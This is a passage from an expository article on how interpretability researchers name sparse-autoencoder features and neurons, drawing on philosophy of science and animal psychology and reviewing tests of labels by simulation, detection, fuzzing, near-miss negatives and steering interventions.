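Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different sizes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The narrow dictionaries learned small fragments, and the widest learned something close to whole digits from the training set. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. Strokes are probably also the easiest of the three to name, although the paper reports no ratings by other people.

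Large dictionaries tend to split features. In earlier work that the authors mention, an autoencoder learned dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts, and coining a term for each would be wasteful. They use a simple model to show when a combination of two properties deserves its own latent. A latent that is active with probability p costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

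bits per input. Take the properties "dog" and "young", each present in 10 percent of inputs. An autoencoder could have one latent for each and use both for a puppy. Or it could have three latents, for young dogs, for other dogs and for other young things. The three-latent version always has a lower L₀, because no two of its latents are ever active together. But if the properties are independent, it costs 0.95 bits per input compared with 0.94 for two latents. If the two occur together in 8 percent of inputs, the three latents cost only 0.69 bits and the two still cost 0.94. By the same reasoning, a combination of familiar concepts earns its own name only if it is much more common than chance would produce.

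Nested concepts give some reason to use qualified terms, which describe a narrow feature as a kind of something familiar. An ordinary autoencoder might have one latent for "bird" and another for "animal other than a bird". A hierarchical code would first encode whether there is an animal and, only if there is one, whether it is a bird. This always takes fewer bits, though the difference may be tiny. If 10 percent of inputs contain an animal and 3 percent contain a bird, the average length falls from 0.560 to 0.557 bits per input.

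Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that description length solves the problems of unwanted splitting, dictionary size, and the uniqueness of the resulting explanation. This claim seems too strong, since the evidence in *Interpretability as Compression* comes mostly from toy calculations and handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more cautious about whether autoencoder explanations are hard to vary. Some latents have little effect on the model's output, so researchers could change those parts of the explanation without much consequence.

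A short description can also be useless to a reader. In their companion paper on the philosophy of explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. The compression paper therefore also requires that people be able to understand each latent without knowing which others are active, just as they understand "big" and "blue" separately in a description of a ball. A label whose meaning depends on whether another latent is active would fail this requirement, however few bits it took.

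### Morgan's canon and "anthropodenial"

Psychologists have long argued about when to describe animals in human terms. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that one should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. For instance, a dog that opened a latched gate could have learned the trick by trial and error, though some of Morgan's contemporaries thought it must have reasoned about the latch. Someone naming a feature might face a similar choice between "anger" and "angry words".

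Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, identifies four versions of the rule, which would give different advice about such a feature:

- The prohibitive version bans mental terms altogether, so "anger" is not an option.
- The conservative version accepts the lowest explanation that fits the data, which is "angry words".
- The restraining version withholds "anger" while "angry words" remains possible, but does not require anyone to accept "angry words".
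- The cautionary version only reminds researchers to consider the lower explanation.

Fitzpatrick thinks psychology needs none of them. Researchers sometimes attribute too little to animals as well as too much, and a default in favour of lower explanations makes attributing too little more likely. The default can also discourage research. Karl von Frisch took decades to establish that honeybees tell each other about foraging sites by dancing, and throughout that time there was a simpler explanation, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick proposes instead that researchers accept an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether higher or lower, and he calls this evidentialism. A researcher who could not tell whether a feature represented "anger" or "angry words" would then report both possibilities, or leave the feature unnamed for now.

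Many psychologists defend Morgan's canon as an application of parsimony. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, considers this a misrepresentation of Morgan. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes Morgan's warning that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". According to Fitzpatrick, Morgan even thought it was generally simpler to explain an animal's behaviour the same way as a person's.

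Morgan had a different argument. *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) reconstructs it without setting out to defend the canon. Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already explains the behaviour, there is less reason to think the higher one evolved. The first assumption may often hold for networks, since a network that represents anger presumably also represents angry words. The second is more doubtful, since BERT carried part-of-speech information it hardly needed.

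Sober, in *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, gives a narrower justification based on statistical model selection. If two models fit the data equally well, the one that posits only lower-level mental states is preferable. In the debate over whether chimpanzees understand other minds, for example, both sides can agree that a subordinate chimpanzee has beliefs about a dominant one's behaviour. *Snipping or Editing?*, a discussion of Sober's work, describes how the lower-level hypothesis "snips" a further step, the subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind. Similarly, a researcher could reasonably drop "anger" as a step between the angry words and the model's output, as long as both labels predicted the same activations. If the feature also fired on a furious letter with no angry words, the two labels would no longer fit equally well and the argument would not apply.

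The primatologist Frans de Waal (1997), in *Are we in anthropodenial?*, argued from parsimony against refusing to describe animals in human terms. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals, or to the animal-like characteristics of humans. He argued that if two closely related species act in the same way, their mental processes are probably the same too, and that supposing a large difference between them adds an assumption. In a later essay, *What I Learned From Tickling Apes*, he objected to relabelling a chimpanzee's kiss "mouth-to-mouth contact". Chimpanzees kiss when they greet each other or make up after a fight, as humans do, and the neutral phrase hides this.

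De Waal did not think a resemblance was enough to justify a human term. Primatologists know from long observation that a rhesus monkey's grin signals submission, though it may look like delight. He wanted researchers to use human terms as hypotheses. Someone who suspects that a chimpanzee gives false alarms to distract others from stolen food can call this deception and then work out what would demonstrate it.

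His parsimony argument depends on common ancestry, which language models do not share with humans. Models learn from human writing, which may lead them to similar categories, but that is a different reason and needs its own evidence. His point that a neutral label can also be wrong still applies. If a feature fires on angry letters in any style, the cautious-sounding label "capital letters and exclamation marks" is false. *Ockham's Razor*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that psychologists have used the razor to criticise both anthropomorphism and anthropodenial. Anyone appealing to it therefore needs to specify which assumptions it would remove.

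### Quine, Goodman and Carnap

Three twentieth-century philosophers proposed general rules for choosing concepts. W. V. Quine recommended conservatism, which means preferring, other things being equal, the hypothesis that conflicts with the fewest existing beliefs (*The Web of Belief*, 1970, with J. S. Ullian). This usually favours reusing a familiar category, but not stretching one. If researchers began to call contempt and disappointment "anger" because one feature responds to all three, they would contradict much of what people believe about anger. A new word would leave those beliefs alone. Quine also held that people may revise any belief if the gain is large enough, so conservatism can delay a new concept but never rules it out.

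In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked which concepts people may rely on for prediction. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but only "green" gives a sensible prediction about the next one. Goodman favored "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it far more often to draw conclusions about new cases. On this view, a researcher should prefer "anger" to an unfamiliar concept that fits the observed activations equally well but makes different predictions. Entrenchment is no reason to keep "anger" if it already fails on 600 tokens. Goodman also left room for new terms by allowing them to inherit entrenchment from related ones.

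Description length already includes something like entrenchment. In a language that had "grue" as a basic word, "green" might need the long definition. "Anger" likewise takes 10 bits because of the history of English, not because of anything in the network. Its short description is a good reason to expect readers to understand the word, but a weaker reason to expect the word to match one of the network's categories. It is perhaps some reason if the network learned from English text.

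In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap gave four conditions for a concept that replaces an inexact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, have exact rules of use, be fruitful (support many general statements), and be as simple as the other three conditions allow. The similarity need not be close. His example was "fish", which once covered any animal that lives in water. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that excludes whales, because more general statements are true of fish in the new sense. A researcher who followed Carnap could keep the word "anger" but give it an exact definition that fits the feature, provided the new concept supported further generalisations about the network.

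This conflicts with the other two rules. Quine would count the change of meaning as a drawback, and a redefined concept has no history of successful predictions of the kind Goodman relied on. Readers who miss the new definition will assume the old meaning, so adding a qualifier or using a new word may be safer than silently redefining the old one.

### Should psychological categories change to fit the brain?

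Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about categories such as attention and memory. In one well-known case, early experiments linked a brain region called the anterior cingulate cortex to "cognitive conflict" in a task, and many researchers then took activity in the region as a sign of conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts how later work showed that physical or mental effort also activates the region when there is no conflict. Russell Poldrack criticised this reasoning from brain activity to a mental process, which is known as reverse inference. Many such inferences are invalid, though the paper argues that rejecting them all would be wrong. The invented feature raises the same problem, since anyone who inferred anger from its activity would be wrong on 300 of its 1,000 firings.

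Such failures may mean that researchers chose the wrong label, or that none of the available labels is right. *Language and/or memory* describes the mapping between mental capacities and brain areas as many-to-many, with one area contributing to several capacities and one capacity involving several areas. This overlap is a reason to doubt the existing categories of mental capacity, but it also makes it hard to say what any area does, and so to find better categories. This is partly why neuroscientists have not agreed on a revision.

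One response is to keep the existing vocabulary and use it more systematically. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* combined 30 studies of 837 people, with 196 experimental conditions and almost 7,000 maps of brain activity. The researchers annotated the maps with terms from a shared vocabulary and trained a decoder to recover the terms from the maps. Combining many studies should reduce the risk of reading too much into one kind of experiment. But like Network Dissection, the decoder can return only terms already on its list. Poldrack himself takes a middle course and has promoted a shared catalogue of mental processes that researchers can test against brain data and revise.

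Michael Anderson favours more extensive revision. His massive redeployment hypothesis is that evolution put existing circuits to new uses while they kept their old ones. *More Thumbs Than Rules* places this hypothesis between strict localisation and the view that the brain works as an undivided whole. One example of reuse in *From Action to Cognition* is that areas for spatial representation may also serve number cognition. "Spatial" would then be too narrow a name for such an area, and "spatial and numerical" would not explain why the two go together. Anderson looks for a term that describes what the area contributes to both. *From Action to Cognition* supports the idea of reuse but calls some of its conclusions provisional, partly because it is unclear over what timescale reuse can reorganise the brain.

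Suppose a feature fires on angry letters, legal threats and requests for refunds. Poldrack's criticism would be a reason not to infer anger from its activity. Anderson's approach would be to look for something common to all three, such as "demands for redress". If one phrase covered them, it would probably also have a lower two-part cost than a list. But the three may have nothing in common. If the mixture results from superposition, researchers can try to separate it into several directions before they revise any vocabulary. Neuroscientists have much less opportunity to do this, because a brain scan averages over very large numbers of neurons.

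## How is a name tested against what activates the feature?

A label implies predictions about where a feature will fire, so researchers can test it on text that wasn't used to choose the label. They usually have a language model, called the scorer, make the predictions from the label alone, then compare those predictions with the feature's real activations. The result depends heavily on which texts the scorer is given, because a label can do very well on the examples that activate the feature most strongly and badly on everything else.

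### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the first widely used score, simulation. GPT-4 read a label and a passage, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations:

r = cov(predicted, real) / (σ_predicted × σ_real)

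Here cov is the covariance and each σ is a standard deviation. The score is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the vast majority of labels scored poorly, but over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8.

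A label can get a high simulation score and still be wrong. In 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source labelling software, gave the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer given only the label "stop" predicts the activations on "please don't stop" perfectly, so the correlation is 1. On "I won't stop at the bus stop" it wrongly includes the second "stop", and the correlation falls to about 0.65. But researchers usually run simulation on a mixture of random text and the examples that activate the feature most strongly, where such sentences are rare. EleutherAI therefore considers simulation biased in favour of broad labels. Simulation also requires the scorer to process about 31 times as many tokens as the two tests that have largely replaced it.

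*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. EleutherAI's version of detection uses 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 20 random passages that do not activate it. Its version of fuzzing uses 70 activating passages, 20 of them with the wrong tokens marked. The average of the two scores correlated with the simulation score at 0.61.

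A gap between a label's detection and fuzzing scores can help locate an error. Suppose a feature fires on the word "the" in legal contracts. The label "the word 'the'" would score well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token in every activating passage, but badly on detection, because nearly every passage contains "the". The label "legal contracts" would score well on detection but give the scorer little help in finding the right token. In practice the comparison is less clear. EleutherAI found that its scorer almost completely failed to recognise wrongly marked passages, possibly because the task was too hard for it.

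### Too broad or too narrow?

Detection treats a label as a classifier, so its errors are again misses (the feature fires but the label does not apply) and false alarms (the reverse), now counted in passages instead of tokens. Two ratios summarise them:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

In a hypothetical example, EleutherAI's feature activates on 100 of 100,000 passages. In 40 of them "stop" follows "don't", and in 60 it follows "won't". The 20 strongest examples all happen to contain "don't", so a language model that sees only those writes the label "'stop' after 'don't'". The feature doesn't activate on two other passages that contain "don't stop", or on 898 that contain "stop" in other contexts. The table compares this label with the plain label "stop", first on a small test and then on all the text.

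| Label | Test passages | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" | 20 strongest, 20 random | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | All 100,000 | 40 | 60 | 2 | 95% | 40% |
| "Stop" | 20 strongest, 20 random | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| "Stop" | All 100,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% | 100% |

Both labels will probably get a perfect score on the small test. The 20 random passages have only about a one-in-six chance of including an irrelevant "stop". On all the text, the first label has many misses, so it is too narrow and needs widening. The second has many false alarms, so it is too broad and needs a qualifier. A label with many errors of both kinds probably names a neighbouring concept that only overlaps with the right one.

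Few labels pass a strict test that counts both kinds of error. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats a label as the claim that a neuron fires on every text that refers to the concept and on no others. By this standard, even the labels with the highest confidence under Bills and colleagues' method had high error rates.

### Near-miss negatives

Random passages are a poor way to find false alarms. EleutherAI reports detection as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. On all 100,000 passages, the plain label "stop" would have a balanced accuracy of 99.5 percent, even though the feature fires on only a tenth of the passages that label covers. "'Stop' after 'don't'" would score 70 percent. If every non-activating passage in the test contained the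 word "stop", the plain label would fall to 50 percent, no better than guessing, while the narrower label would stay at 70.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test labels on sentences that are similar to activating ones but don't activate the feature. They find these sentences with a similarity measure and report that they are more effective at showing that a label is false. The test also exposed biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad and don't allow for a feature responding to several things. To correct this, they write each label as a set of separate components and refine it over several rounds.

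Another way to find near misses is to use passages that activate a similar latent, meaning one whose direction is close to that of the latent under test. EleutherAI tried this, but similar latents may fire on the same passage, and its method did not fully allow for that. EleutherAI also had a language model write ten passages to fit a label and checked whether they activated the feature. For a significant fraction of labels they did not, either because the model wrote poor examples or because the label left out some necessary context. This method can only find false alarms, which are passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. A model given the label "'stop' after 'don't'" is unlikely to write a sentence with "won't", so the test would not show whether the feature fires there too.

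Near misses seem especially important for testing abstract labels, because an abstract concept occurs alongside many simpler things. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines latents that appear to respond to reasoning and concludes that autoencoders can favour simple cues that merely accompany reasoning.

### One unit, several datasets

Misses are hard to find if all the test passages come from the same source as the examples behind the label. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked up the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer. These sentences asked about the meaning of songs in a dataset of Quora questions, began with dates and described events in Wikipedia, and were about people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat in novels. Anyone who used only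 one of these datasets would have had a plausible label and no sign that anything was wrong.

Unit 221 was not unusual, since the units that two annotators examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets. The annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the strongest examples for some unit or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of strongest examples, compared with 14 percent of the random sets. Random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as single units did (82 percent), so a pattern in the ten strongest examples is poor evidence that a direction has any special role in the network.

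Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so these sentences differ between datasets. Annotator error may have contributed too. But not every pattern was an illusion. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a unit in 27 percent of the combinations tested. In 5.9 percent, it changed in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, about twice the share expected if the two datasets were unrelated.

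These results are for BERT's units and for representations of whole sentences, but van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that sparse autoencoders do not entirely avoid the problem. They scored the same latents by simulation on two large collections of general web text, and the ten best-scoring latents on each overlapped less than expected by chance. Being specific to web text could explain why a latent scores well on web text and badly on computer code, but not why the best latents differ between two collections of web text.

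### The same sentence in two alphabets

A more controlled test changes a text's form but keeps its meaning. Serbian suits this test because its speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets, along with a paraphrase of each. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features.

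Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content, not spelling or grammar. Such a latent should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did not.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
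| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, latents failed on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. Part of this difference is due to how the latents were selected, since every one had already fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence. Comparing Serbian in its two alphabets avoids this problem. Failure rates in the two alphabets did not clearly differ at layer 16, but at layer 53 failures were 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic as in Latin script (95 percent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). One latent labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

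Karne calls these failures misses, because the feature misses the concept. In the terms used above they are false alarms, because the label applies and the feature does not fire. That would normally mean the label is too broad, but one could also keep the label and say that the feature makes mistakes, as Harding's condition of misrepresentation allows. Two findings give some support to this second reading. The latents active on an English sentence and on its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, so many of them seem to track meaning. The failures were also most common in the forms that are probably rarest in the training data, as one would expect if the model had learned the concept imperfectly.

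It seems best to keep the name "Olympic athletes" and list the languages it was tested in. Anyone using the feature to monitor a model needs to know those languages, and the label doesn't include them. The failure rates may be somewhat too high, because Karne checked only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that fired on an earlier word would count as a failure. A latent that had been replaced by a more general one would also count as a failure.

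### Random networks as a baseline

A label can fit a feature well even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random parameters. They then generated labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

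In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions were so similar that their curves overlapped. The difference was larger in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in single-layer models. Heap and colleagues also included a control that gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared, and the scores for it were close to chance.

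One possible explanation is that a random network still receives the same vector whenever a given word appears, so an autoencoder can find latents for single words. One latent from an untrained network fired on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, simulators or shoes. "The word 'trainers'" would be an accurate label for it and would probably score well, but it would not show that the network represented the concept of training.

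To tell such latents apart from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. H is zero if the latent fires on only one token, and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. The average H rose in later layers of trained networks, while in random networks it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. Only the trained networks had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

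The result means that a good score is not enough to justify naming a latent after a concept. Before calling a latent "coaching", a researcher should check that the label predicts activations better than a list of the words on which the latent most often fires. Heap and colleagues explicitly say that the result does not mean autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

### How to read a low score

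A label may score low by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 means all of it. When they drew new activating examples for latents of a small Pythia model, the figure was only 0.18 for detection and slightly below zero for simulation. At 0.18, a researcher would have to average about 14 draws before three quarters of the variation reflected the features. When they changed only the wording of the labels, the figure was 0.24 for fuzzing and 0.82 for detection, so fuzzing was much more sensitive to wording. Average scores over many latents hardly changed, so the problem is easy to miss in papers that report only averages.

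A score may stay low for several reasons, and OpenAI's work provides some evidence for three of them. First, the label may be wrong. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing how the neurons responded. Second, the explainer, the model that writes the labels, may be too weak. Average scores rose with the explainer's capability, and in 2023 people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. Third, the feature may be a mixture. Scores improved when the researchers changed the activation function of the network under study, perhaps because its units then mixed fewer things together. OpenAI also mentions that a neuron may represent a single concept that people have no words for, but did not test for this.

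*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) offers a way to begin separating these, an intruder test that uses no label. A person or a language model sees five passages, four that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to find the one that does not. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from a small language model and were right 64 percent of the time, or 78 percent when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored over 80 percent on a third of the latents and under 30 percent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the latents in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

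If people can find the intruder but the label scores badly, the feature is probably coherent but poorly described. If they cannot find it, a better description is unlikely to help, at least until someone sorts the activating passages into groups. The table shows one way to combine the intruder test with other tests.

| Reason for the low score | Intruder test | What else to try | Expected result |
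|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Passed | The same explainer with different examples and near misses | The score rises |
| Weak explainer | Passed | A stronger model or a person with the same examples | The score rises |
| Mixed feature | Failed or borderline | Sort the activating passages into groups, then test and label each | Each group passes and gets a good label |
| No short description | Passed | A longer description, or a set of examples in place of a label | Only these raise the score |

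An ordinary category can also be divided into groups, so finding groups is not enough to show a mixture. Pictures of arch bridges and suspension bridges form two groups, but people would still recognise both as bridges and pass the test on the full set. A mixture is more likely if the groups pass separately but the full set fails. The scorer can also cause a failure, which a researcher can check by giving the same label to a different scorer.

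Some latents will fail the intruder test no matter how the passages are grouped. They may be noise, or they may represent something that neither people nor the language model can recognise from examples, and the test cannot distinguish these two cases. They may also be easier to describe by their effects on the model's output. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9b with a detection score of only 0.6 and no simple pattern in the text that activates it, but when it is active, the model produces words to do with reputation.

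## How is a name tested against what the feature does?

A feature that fires on a concept may have a different role in the network, or none. A feature that fires on "coffee" could lead the model to write about coffee, or help it produce any word that begins with the same letters. The text that activates the feature often fits both explanations, so researchers change the feature and see how the output changes. Labels often fail this test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even neurons with high-confidence labels had little causal effect on the concepts in those labels.

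### What a label predicts

A label makes a prediction for each of three interventions:

- Steering with the feature should produce more of the named concept in the output. If something else appears, the label does not describe the feature's effect.
- Ablation should make the model do worse where it needs the concept and about as well as before elsewhere. Equal damage everywhere counts against the label, and so does no damage at all.
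- Swapping records the feature's value on one text and inserts it while the model processes another. The label predicts that the output will follow the first text as far as the concept is concerned, and the second text in every other respect. It fails if the output stays the same or if unrelated properties change too.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* compares the labels of latents in Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, with the effects of steering those latents. One latent in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved as its label predicts. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they suppressed it, the model no longer named coffee as the part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil.

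A latent in layer 29 has almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it also fires on "coffin". The table compares this label with a competing one. The funeral sentence comes from the experiment, and the other two tests are invented.

| Intervention on the layer 29 latent | Prediction of "references to coffee" | Prediction of "the letters 'coff'" |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify it after "My favorite drink is" | More coffee | More coffee |
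| Suppress it after "at the funeral, five people lowered the" | "Coffin" stays as likely | "Coffin" becomes less likely |
| Copy its value from a text about espresso into "The undertaker ordered a new" | "Coffin" does not become more likely | "Coffin" becomes more likely |

With the latent suppressed, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". This counts against the label "references to coffee". Because the model still wrote about the same object, it also suggests that the latent affects the word's spelling and not its meaning. Amplifying the latent after "My favorite drink is" would not have revealed the problem, because a label about coffee and a label about spelling predict the same result.

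The suppression was much stronger than an ablation. The researchers used a steering coefficient of −20, while −1 is enough to remove a latent's contribution under the paper's formula. Swapping avoids such extremes because it inserts a value that the feature takes on real text.

### Business in, war out

Some features need one label for their inputs and another for their effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Those sentences suggest the label "business competition", but amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to write about war. Both findings would make sense if the feature promotes "war" in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

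Steering the model after a neutral opening such as "I think" would make it write about war, which would count against "business competition" as a description of the feature's output. An ablation could then test the combined label. If the label is right, removing the feature should make "war" less likely after "The two supermarkets started a price" but hardly change its probability after "In 1939, Germany invaded Poland and started a". If "war" became equally unlikely in both sentences, the feature would contribute to "war" in general, and only its inputs would be limited to business.

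This feature probably does not need a coined word. A qualified phrase such as "rivalry described as war" covers both sides.

### Descriptions written from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to label a feature without looking at the text that activates it. The first, vocabulary projection, computes

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the model's last activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result w shows which tokens the direction would promote or suppress if it acted on the output directly. The second method, token change, amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

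They compared these labels with ordinary ones, written from activating text, in two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers steered the model separately with the feature and with two others chosen at random. A language model judge read the label and chose which of the three sets of generated text the label described. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

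For autoencoders on the main activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, labels from activating text passed the output test 49 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for vocabulary projection and 55 percent for token change. Labels from activating text did better on the input test, although the gap could be small. A label based on both output methods passed that test 53 percent of the time, 3.5 points less often than a label from activating text. Combining activating text with output information gave the best results for Gemma 2 on both tests, beating the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

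The output test is fairly lenient. Two random features rarely have effects close to those of the feature under study, so a label like "conflict" would probably pass the test for the war feature. A harder version would include a feature for physical violence or sports rivalry, for the same reason that near misses improve a detection test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the labels of 100 features that had passed both tests, comparing each feature's input label, from activating text, with its output label, from vocabulary projection. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with the war feature, and for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13 had no clear relation. So even for features that passed both tests, a single label often left out part of what the feature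 does.

Output labels can also suggest what a seemingly dead latent responds to. The researchers took latents of Gemma 2 that had never fired in a large sample of text and built prompts from the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62 percent of the latents trained on the model's main activations, but only 9 percent of those trained on the output of its MLP layers, which process each token separately. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and a single token, so they don't show that the latents fire in ordinary text.

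Both methods favour existing words because they start from tokens in the model's vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may work poorly for features that are hard to put into words, such as a token's position in the text.

### Do interpretable features steer better?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent of Gemma 2 two scores, both based on the 20 tokens it promotes most according to vocabulary projection. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the rank and probability of the highest-ranked of the 20. Most latents did not score high on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Latents in between tended to score low on both.

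One latent that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". That output is consistent with the label "primary", because a feature that marks the current word as "primary" should make the model continue with whatever usually follows, and "school" often does. Before testing a label, a researcher therefore has to decide whether it describes the text so far or the text to come.

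The input score does not measure how easy it is to describe a latent's inputs. The war feature's inputs have an obvious description, but its input score would probably be low because it fires on business vocabulary and promotes different words. The scores are more useful for choosing latents to steer with. Arad and colleagues report that discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

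Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the relationship on a larger scale in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, training 90 autoencoders on three language models. They gave each autoencoder an interpretability score, based on a detection test of its latents' labels, and a steering score, based on how clearly the named concept appears in the output, how fluent the text is and how well it follows instructions. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

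Wang and colleagues then kept only latents that, when amplified, strongly affected the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores roughly doubled, but their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero. The study shows that a good average score on activating text is weak evidence that the features will produce the concepts they are named after. It compares whole autoencoders, so it does not show how often an individual label fails.

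Even scores on activating text can be hard to interpret. An informal experiment in 2026 labelled 40 latents of Gemma-3-27B either from activating text or from another model's plain-language descriptions of the activations. Average detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance for both kinds of label. This may be partly because the labels came from each latent's five strongest examples, while the tests used the next ten, which often had little to do with the first five.

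The result led the experiment's author to propose four categories:

- Input features, which one can describe from the tokens at and just before the peak of activation.
- Output features, which one can describe from the tokens that follow, such as a feature whose peak always comes just before the name of a capital city.
- Cross features, which make sense only if one considers the text on both sides of the peak.
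- Obscure features, which neither activating text nor promoted tokens explain.

Under the proposal, methods that need little compute would label input and output features, a stronger language model would label cross features, and people would examine the obscure ones. The author has not tested this classification. It would sort features by how similar the surrounding text is across examples, which is not a causal test. A feature that always fires before the name of a capital city might only indicate that such a name is likely to come next, without making the model write it.

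### Freiesleben's demand

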